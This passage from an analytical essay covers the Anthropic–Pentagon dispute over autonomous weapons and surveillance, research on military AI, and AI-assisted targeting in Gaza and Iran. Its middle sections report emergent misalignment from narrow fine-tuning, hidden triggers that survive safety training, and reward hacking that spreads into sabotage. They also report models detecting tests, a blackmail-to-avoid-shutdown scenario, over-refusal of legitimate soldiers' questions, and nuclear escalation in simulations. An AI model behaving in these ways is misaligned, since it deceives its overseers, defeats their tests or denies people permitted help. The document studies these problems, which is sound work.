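Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so must involve deception or subversion. Otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that openly enforced a restriction it disliked. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could also apply to a company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that sends software updates.

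Henderson's reading seems more natural, since a law about sabotage is an odd place to prohibit openly stated terms of sale. But the majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other, and presumably chose the different words on purpose.

The difference in wording explains why Anthropic's good faith mattered in only one court, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and that Michael's memo complained about its statements to the press. She concluded that the government was punishing speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The D.C. majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The Pentagon had, after all, kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy.

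Both courts could be partly right, because they were judging different acts, and a government can have a good reason to drop a supplier but still punish it unlawfully. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott, which affected businesses that had nothing to do with the military. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

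They also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered because the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic controlled models already in use. The D.C. majority called the missing steps harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is hard to reconcile with the government's later retreat from its position on Anthropic's control, though the majority relied on what Anthropic does in training, which a hearing would not have changed.

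Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction, and the court had not announced a decision by late November.

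### Who should limit the use of force

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument behind the insults is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can remove a chief executive who writes limits into a contract. If one company may refuse to help with autonomous weapons, another may refuse to help defend Taiwan. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal disliked it when Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

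Limits written by a supplier can also be impractical. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, since the contract otherwise allowed no exceptions, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

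Refusals that come from a model's training are a more troubling possibility than refusals written into a contract. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. There is no sign that the agency suspected malice, but a similar refusal in battle could lead to deaths. The D.C. majority's concern therefore has some basis, although the military uses a different version of Claude and tests each new model before deploying it.

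Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something is not a veto. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. A manufacturer also knows things about its product that its customers do not. A parachute maker that says its parachutes are unsafe below 150 metres is not dictating how the army conducts airborne operations.

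It also isn't clear that elected officials had set the limits Anthropic was supposed to defer to. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to its directive on autonomous weapons, but no law generally restricts the weapons themselves, so "any lawful use" left their use mostly to the Pentagon's own policy. The government's argument is weakest on surveillance, because the constitutional limits there exist to protect citizens from their government, and it would be strange to let that government be the only judge of how far it may go.

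The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case lists supporting briefs from former civilian heads of the armed services, other former national security officials, and Leon Panetta, who has led both the Pentagon and the CIA. These former officials could support the company without sharing its view of autonomous weapons, because the legal question was how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Still, they would have had little reason to help if they thought the refusal put troops in serious danger.

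A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Catholic teaching on autonomous weapons is stricter than the company's position. Anthropic's reliability argument gives it a reason to refuse to supply them only until Claude is reliable enough. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. If he was right, a supplier would be justified in refusing even if its product worked perfectly.

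The only outside brief filed in support of the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Anthropic's greater support is weak evidence that it was right. Technology trade associations, for example, filed in support of Anthropic, but they have an obvious interest in suppliers' freedom. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support of Anthropic, and they had less to gain because their employers were competing for the same military work.

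Elected officials should decide what the armed forces do, and a company may decide what it will make. These principles are compatible in most cases, but they conflict when the military cannot replace the supplier. By Hegseth's own account, it could replace Anthropic. The government was therefore entitled to stop buying Claude, and it had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of systems that other companies built for it. It had no reasonable case for a boycott by companies whose dealings with Anthropic were unrelated to defence.

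The boycott also supports the worry that arming can make a state worse. A government that punishes a company for criticising its plans for military AI damages freedom of speech, one of the values its weapons are supposed to protect. But a court blocked the punishment within a month, which fits Friedberg's account of American institutions better than Lasswell's garrison state.

### What the refusal changed

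The Pentagon could still get AI from OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's agreement with the Pentagon also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It barred the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control.

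That adds very little to Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to choose each target. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in his rival's deal "safety theater", which was a little unfair. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards it controlled, so it might be able to notice or prevent a forbidden use. Anthropic had the stronger written promise but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI also strengthened its wording on surveillance of Americans within days, after public criticism.

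Other companies seem to have been at least as accommodating. xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly made a similar agreement in April, eight years after its employees' protest over Maven.

Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to slow autonomous weapons, and there is no public evidence that it kept even one from being built. Claude may not have been important to such weapons anyway, because a drone's small computer cannot run a model that large, though a model on a distant server could help direct a swarm. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence and planning, where it was most useful. The Pentagon relied on it in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

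Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes an interview in which Michael said that by November the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development, which are much broader limits than the two in the California judgment. He may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms, which would matter to defence contractors that buy Claude themselves. If he meant the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon, his account conflicts with the court's.

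The dispute cost Anthropic less than it feared. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Lin's injunction blocked most of them. According to Adevărul, Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win in court. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the threat may deter other companies even though it did not change Anthropic's mind.

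The refusal may even have led the government to make later refusals harder. In a June memorandum that looks like a response to it, Trump told agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly interfere with military AI. But the dispute also made the Pentagon's terms public and gave voters a reason to care about them. The bill that members of Congress introduced in July would put into law a limit on weapons much like the one Anthropic wanted, though it is hard to know how much the dispute influenced it.

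None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong to refuse. Burckhardt's objection applies to companies as well as to rulers, and if it is wrong to supply a weapon, it is still wrong when a competitor is ready to supply it. But one company's refusal does little to restrain a state that wants the weapon. The refusal also gave China no reason to hold back, since the American government had not restrained itself.

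A refusal would have more effect if all the suppliers made it together, or if the company refusing could not be replaced. Anthropic briefly came close to being irreplaceable. In April, seven weeks after Trump ordered agencies to drop the company, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. A company whose model nobody else could match might well get the government to accept its limits, but it would also have the kind of unelected power over the military that Hegseth complained about.

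## What training a model to kill may do to the model

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous warfare mainly because Claude might do it badly. A less obvious worry is that training a model to kill well might make it behave worse in its other work. A state that armed itself with such a model could damage the software it also uses to write code, read intelligence reports and advise officials.

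### Three separate worries

Some people object that killing by machine wrongs the victim even if the weapon never makes a mistake. Obeying the law would not be enough either. In *Harming virtuously?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2024 panel discussion, Leah West of Carleton University pointed out that the laws of war do not require anyone to act with integrity, honesty or responsibility.

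Others fear that the weapon will fail, or that an enemy will turn it on its owner. Weapons failed long before modern AI. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) recalls that a timing error in an American Patriot battery let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991, and that Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. Engineers can trace such faults through a conventional program's rules, but they cannot do this with a large neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, because it learns its behaviour from data.

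The third worry is that training a model to kill may damage the model itself, even if the weapon hits only what it should. The damage would appear in the model's other work, so testing the weapon would not reveal it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of model. A self-guiding drone in Ukraine needs only a small image classifier, which picks out the part of a video frame that probably shows a truck. Such a classifier can still learn the wrong pattern. CNAS describes a game-playing program that practised on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. A classifier that had only seen trucks on roads might similarly mistake anything on a road for a truck. But it has no other tasks, such as giving medical advice, that the training could affect.

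A large language model uses mostly the same parameters, the billions of numbers it learned in training, to fix a program, comfort a patient or draft an order, so training it for one task can affect how it does the others. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing about strategy and deception, so it can draw lessons from a few thousand examples that are much broader than the examples themselves. The worry therefore applies to the software agents that the Pentagon wants for managing battles, but hardly at all to the software that lets a drone follow a truck.

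### How insecure code made a model malicious

The best evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread comes from computer programming. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without warning of it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer alter the copy.

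The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. When the researchers asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers, who first reported the result in 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

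More capable models were more vulnerable. The rate was about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and close to zero in weaker models. Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 percent.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models in three other ways:

- on secure code;
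- on examples of complying with harmful requests;
- on the same insecure code, but with a user who had asked for it and given a reason, such as teaching.

None of these models became broadly misaligned in the same way. The most revealing case is the model trained on identical code that the user had asked to be flawed. The only difference was that the assistant was no longer betraying the person it was supposed to help. Betley and colleagues infer that the perceived intention behind the training examples matters more than their content alone.

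Later work suggests how this might happen inside the model. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that seem to control a whole character, including one they named a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then becomes active when users ask about other things. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in partly the same way for the training examples and for unrelated test questions. It also reports that the model's activity before that training can be used to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the new examples.

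The researchers measured these rates with a few questions they selected, and another AI model graded the answers. Betley and colleagues accept that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. They describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a model's answers about enslaving humanity do not necessarily reflect a plan. In one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, and later training on good examples reduced it.

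Two other results should worry an army more. The models misbehaved more often when a question had the same format as the training examples, and the researchers could train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. A model trained on requests for air strikes might therefore pass a test of civilian questions but misbehave when a message looked like an order.

### An experiment on surveillance and autonomy

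In 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a small informal experiment applied this method to the two uses the company had refused. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on three sets of 3,000 questions with bad answers. Two sets encouraged disregard for privacy, one weakly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash action without supervision.

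They then asked each copy open-ended questions, and another model graded the answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was harmful, coherent and unrelated to the training topic.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Weak disregard for privacy | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Strong disregard for privacy | 11.25% | 55.0 |
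| Rash independent action | 0% | 74.3 |

These results are modest evidence that training a model for mass surveillance could corrupt it, but they don't support the same fear about autonomous weapons. However, none of the training data was about weapons. The experimenters tested independent action in general because they thought that was what Anthropic objected to. Their model was also much less capable than the ones in which Betley and colleagues mainly found the effect. The zero result for rash action is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a model like Claude.

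The result on privacy has a similar limitation. The model learned from bad advice, whereas an intelligence agency might train a model to watch particular people under a warrant. Many citizens would object to that too, but this training would not teach the model to mislead people who ask it for help.

### Whether lawful killing resembles bad advice

The training sets that corrupted models nearly all showed an assistant doing something wrong, usually to the person it was talking to. Killing an enemy soldier in battle is usually lawful, and most non-pacifists think it can be right. Officers would openly ask a targeting model for targets, so it would not need to deceive anyone on its own side. This is closer to the training set in which the user asked for insecure code, which did not make the model malicious. If Betley and colleagues are right about how much intention matters, training a model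 for lawful killing should corrupt it much less than training it to secretly sabotage a user's program.

That is reassuring only if the training data are lawful and honest. An army's records of its strikes will include mistakes, and may include reports that list dead civilians as fighters. A model trained on such records could learn that lying about the dead is part of the job.

The way developers reward a model creates another risk. CNAS explains that much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Models sometimes earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted, and those that learn to cheat in one setting can become more prone to sabotage and deception in others. If an army rewarded a model for every target it found, the model might learn to classify more things as targets.

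When developers told a model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it was less likely to start misbehaving elsewhere, apparently because it had not learned to think of itself as breaking the rules. This fits the result on insecure code. The finding suggests that a state training a model for targeting should tell it plainly what the work is and why it is lawful, instead of disguising the work as a puzzle about shapes on a map.

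CNAS also suspects that fiction plays a part. Language models are trained on many stories in which a military AI turns against its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence how models behave. A model used as a weapon might act like the AIs in those stories.

### Why testing may miss the problem

Improving an unreliable model usually makes it less dangerous, but a misaligned model may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things. A more capable version would find more of them. Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" is riskier than it sounds, because the next version of the model may not fix the fault.

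A misaligned model can also pass its tests. Some models can now detect when they are being tested. In certain safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to detecting tests, the model misbehaved more. Anthropic researchers have also built models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and the hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training.

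CNAS thinks the risk may be higher in military work than elsewhere. War produces situations that no training set included, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Military work also requires secrecy, deception and force, while developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS wants the government to build realistic test environments, run exercises that assume the model is working against its operators, and buy from at least two independent developers so that one company's mistake does not affect every system. It does not conclude that the United States should slow down.

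These recommendations seem sensible, but there is little evidence that military settings make models more likely to misbehave. CNAS itself says researchers have done little work on the question. Many of the most alarming results come from contrived scenarios, such as one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. A soldier's request for a supply plan doesn't give a model a similar reason to misbehave.

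### When models refuse soldiers

Soldiers have the opposite problem with many ordinary models, which refuse to answer legitimate questions about violence. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions of the kind soldiers ask. The researchers put these to 31 public models and three military ones, and counted outright refusals and evasive answers separately.

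The models differed widely. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7 percent of the questions, and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 1.5 percent. One of Amazon's models had the highest rate of outright refusal, at 98.2 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2 percent and refused 45.1 percent.

The veterans chose questions because a model was likely to refuse them, so these figures do not show how often models refuse soldiers in general. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so gains if public ones look useless to soldiers. Still, an alarming question can be legitimate. To avoid bombs, a soldier may need to know how terrorists build and place them, and a refusal could get someone killed.

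Training a model for military work evidently doesn't have to make it more willing to take part in war. The company built one of its military models from a public OpenAI model. It found that the public model refused 97 percent of the veterans' questions and that the new model, after its military training, still refused 96.7 percent.

Developers can remove most of these refusals. Betley and colleagues found that comparison models trained to comply with harmful requests did not turn against their users, which suggests that removing refusals need not make a model malicious. But such a model would just as readily help someone who stole it, or an officer who wanted to carry out a massacre.

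### What happened in simulated nuclear crises

A model can be loyal and still give terrible advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns.

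At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne describes the models as "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold.

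GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games to the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent, though it tried to limit the damage by striking only military targets and avoiding cities. A tester who had watched only the open-ended games would have thought the model much safer than it was.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. To imitate accidents, Payne's rules occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and this caused the other two wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen drastic steps short of all-out war.

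Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The countries were fictional, and the rules set conditions for winning, so a model that made concessions could expect to lose. Willingness to escalate was generally an advantage. A human player who used a nuclear weapon in a board game with the same rules would not necessarily use one in office. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that Payne's claims are more careful than most of the headlines about them.

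*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports a very different initial result. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

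Researchers have proposed three explanations for the escalation. Payne attributes it mainly to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which contains far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the objectives the game gives its players, but they ran each version only a few times and so cannot tell. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with the same model, varying whether players choose from a menu or move freely, and whether they are given a goal or set their own.

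If the models themselves cause the escalation, an army needs different models, but if the goal causes it, officers can set it off with an ordinary instruction. Max Lamparth of Stanford reports an example in Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024). In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, researchers told a model to avoid casualties on its own side, and it opened fire, turning a standoff into a battle.

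The researchers used models not trained for war, so none of these experiments tested what lethal training does. They show that a model may recommend something disastrous without such training. In an earlier simulation that Stanford HAI describes, all five models escalated, and the worst was the only one not trained on human feedback, a standard way of making models safer. Safety training may therefore restrain a model in a crisis, although one model is very little evidence.

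Simulations also cannot show what a president would do with the advice. A president might ignore it out of distrust for the model, or accept it when tired and short of time.

### Can a model learn the laws of war?

Armies have always taught people to kill, and most veterans do not commit murder when they return to civilian life. Perhaps a model could also learn when it may use force, whom it must spare, and that the permission ends with the mission. CNAS makes a similar comparison, saying that security tasks will demand of AI "what they demand of human operators". Human operators and models must both be able to keep secrets, deceive enemies and break ordinary rules when authorised, without carrying those habits into the rest of their work.

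The experiments on insecure code give this reply some support, since the same code had very different effects depending on the reason for writing it. A model can evidently learn that an act is acceptable in one context without concluding that every act is acceptable.

Lamparth is sceptical of a similar proposal, to train models on military data and keep a person in charge. He points out that no training method can guarantee that a model will follow a precise rule, such as never harming unarmed combatants, and that a few words of gibberish may be enough to make a peaceful model aggressive. He wants a treaty that would postpone the use of language models in military decisions until such guarantees exist or states agree on when deployment is justified. Requiring a guarantee is too strict if the requirement applies only to machines, because no army can guarantee that its soldiers will obey the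 law either. A fairer test would compare how often, and how badly, models and soldiers break the law.

A model trained to kill differs from a soldier in several ways. A soldier who goes bad is one person, and others in his unit may stop him. But ten thousand copies of a model all share any fault that training left in it, so a phrase that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all. A court can also punish a soldier, which gives other soldiers a reason to behave.

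Soldiers must also refuse clearly unlawful orders. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to achieve "zero refusals". That is a reasonable aim for legitimate questions, but a model that also helped plan the killing of prisoners would not have learned the laws of war. Amodei fears that a drone army would remove the check that soldiers provide by refusing such orders. A military model should therefore refuse far less often than today's public models, but it should still refuse clearly unlawful orders.

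Researchers could test the comparison with soldiers fairly directly. They would start with four copies of one capable model and treat each differently:

1. Train one copy on lawful decisions about targets, with the legal reasons, including many cases where the right answer is not to fire.
2. Train another on the same battles but reward it only for destroying targets.
3. Train another on harmless military work of similar difficulty, such as planning supplies.
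4. Leave the last copy alone.

All four copies would then answer civilian questions, some of them formatted like military orders. They would also receive unlawful orders and take part in long exercises that gave as few clues as possible that they were tests. If the copy that had learned the law behaved as well in civilian matters as the one that had planned supplies, and also refused the unlawful orders, the comparison with soldiers would look much stronger. If it behaved worse despite learning from lawful examples, that would be the first direct support for the fear that killing corrupts the model. Comparing it with the copy rewarded only for destruction would show how much the legal reasons had helped.

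No experiment like this appears to be public. The Pentagon has the money and the realistic data to run one, and it has a strong interest in the result because it wants to use the same few models for much of its work.

In the meantime, a government could train a separate model for targeting and keep it away from all other work. It should not use that model to help train others, because CNAS warns that a misaligned model in that role could pass its faults on to its successors. Two models would cost more than one, but not much more for a defence budget, and the state would not have to give up any weapon. Separating the models would protect the officials and citizens who rely on the other model, but not the people living where the targeting model is used.

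## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI to find targets faster. As far as anyone has shown, people still approved the strikes, so these systems are not autonomous weapons. Both countries are democracies, and each had much stronger forces than its enemy. If strength keeps a state good, it should have helped both governments keep their own limits on killing civilians.

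### How Lavender and the Gospel produce targets

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published in April 2024. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, none of whom he named. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts, which describe roughly these steps:

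1. The army trained a machine-learning system on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, such as whom they contacted and how often they changed phones.
2. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Commanders chose a cut-off, and everyone above it became a suspect. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.
4. An officer approved each name, typically after about 20 seconds.
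5. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when the person entered his family home.
6. The air force bombed the house, usually at night, and often used unguided bombs if the target was junior.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches surveillance data for buildings that militants may be using and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on for attack. +972 reported that the system generates targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, while analysts used to produce about 50 a year.

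### Twenty seconds for each name

Early in the war, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the underlying intelligence, according to the extract from +972 in Longreads (2024). One officer said the reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and used the 20 seconds they spent on each target mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army knew that about 10 percent of the names were errors, some of them people with no link to a militant group.

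A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 names means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked to be killed. The army got this rate by checking a sample of several hundred names, so it covers only mistakes about who belonged to an armed group. It excludes strikes that killed a family after the target had left the house, which the officers said also happened. Checking that the target was male would not have caught most mistakes of either kind.

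The army probably had enough people to do a better check. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 26 officers about a month of eight-hour days, and the country had called up some 300,000 reservists. Officers who could read the intelligence were much scarcer than reservists, but the length of the list alone doesn't explain why the review was so short.

+972 also reported that in the first weeks of the war the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. According to the same investigation, software miscalculated how many civilians were in the target's home. An officer trying to follow the limit could therefore still kill more civilians than it allowed.

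### What Israel denies and what others found

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The denial is hard to reconcile with a recorded talk from February 2023 by an Israeli intelligence officer, who described a machine-learning tool that found people who resembled known militants. He said the army had used the tool in Gaza in 2021, but that people made the decisions.

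Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" and a tool that tracked phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. It considered Lavender's ratings a risky basis for attacks and phone location data too inaccurate to guide a strike on its own. Phones change hands in wartime, and a signal from a nearby mast does not show which house someone is in.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack that killed about 1,200 people, the Israeli army let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Before the war, officers were rarely allowed to risk ten or more. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods were lawful. According to +972, the broad approval for Lavender came about two weeks into the war, so the army had loosened its limit on civilian deaths before it came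 to depend on the software.

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about one in six of the dead. The army disputed the figures, and the database would have missed any fighters Israeli intelligence could not name. The figures also cover the whole war, so they don't show how many people died because of Lavender.

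### AI in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April ended the main campaign, though The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) reports smaller American strikes as late as November.

American officers planned the strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets officers follow a target from identification to attack in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon reportedly used AI to evaluate whether attacks would be legal, which would have given software a part in one of the main checks on AI-assisted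 targeting.

Claude works inside Maven, and the military kept using it despite the dispute with Anthropic. According to The Decoder, anonymous sources told The Washington Post that the two systems together had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) warns against treating Claude as the whole system. A target that Maven recommended did not necessarily come from Claude, and no public record shows which component performed which task.

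Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a statement DefenseScoop reported in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days.

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its Iran campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper put the campaign at nearly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If Cooper is right, the military could reach about half this scale without Maven, rather than a tenth, at least with months to prepare. Maven may have done more to shorten planning than to increase the number of targets the military could hit.

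### Who struck the school in Minab, and why

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 168.

The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found it responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

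The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility in 2026.

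The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that the targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, so either their images were older than reported or nobody looked closely. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence on targets in Iran needed rechecking. The warnings apparently concerned old intelligence in general, not the school specifically.

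United Nations investigators concluded in September that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. They considered the United States reckless because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. CNN's account of the warnings, if correct, supports the finding, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the investigators thought the school was the intended point of impact, and that the White House and the State Department rejected their report.

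### Was AI at fault?

Some early accounts linked the strike to Claude. One local news site quoted a Pentagon programmer who said the department had built a "Claude-based system" into many of its core decisions. But no public evidence shows that Claude, or any other program, first labeled the school a military site. The label was years old when the site went into Maven along with other possible targets.

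Still, Maven listed the school as a recommended target for the first day, so the software passed on a human mistake and may have made the target seem more urgent. Bloomberg's sources also say that some officers relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

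Palantir has since added a feature that looks for signs that a target is unsuitable, and a person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This check might therefore have saved the school if somebody had asked for it earlier.

The United States made a very similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps, the military's databases showed the embassy at its old address, and an intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the attack.

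By 2026 the Pentagon had dismissed most of the people whose job was to catch such mistakes. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration had built up units to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth cut several teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school, partly because commanders had left them out of the planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have saved the school, but the specialists' work included mapping the civilians around a target, and the school had a football pitch visible from space.

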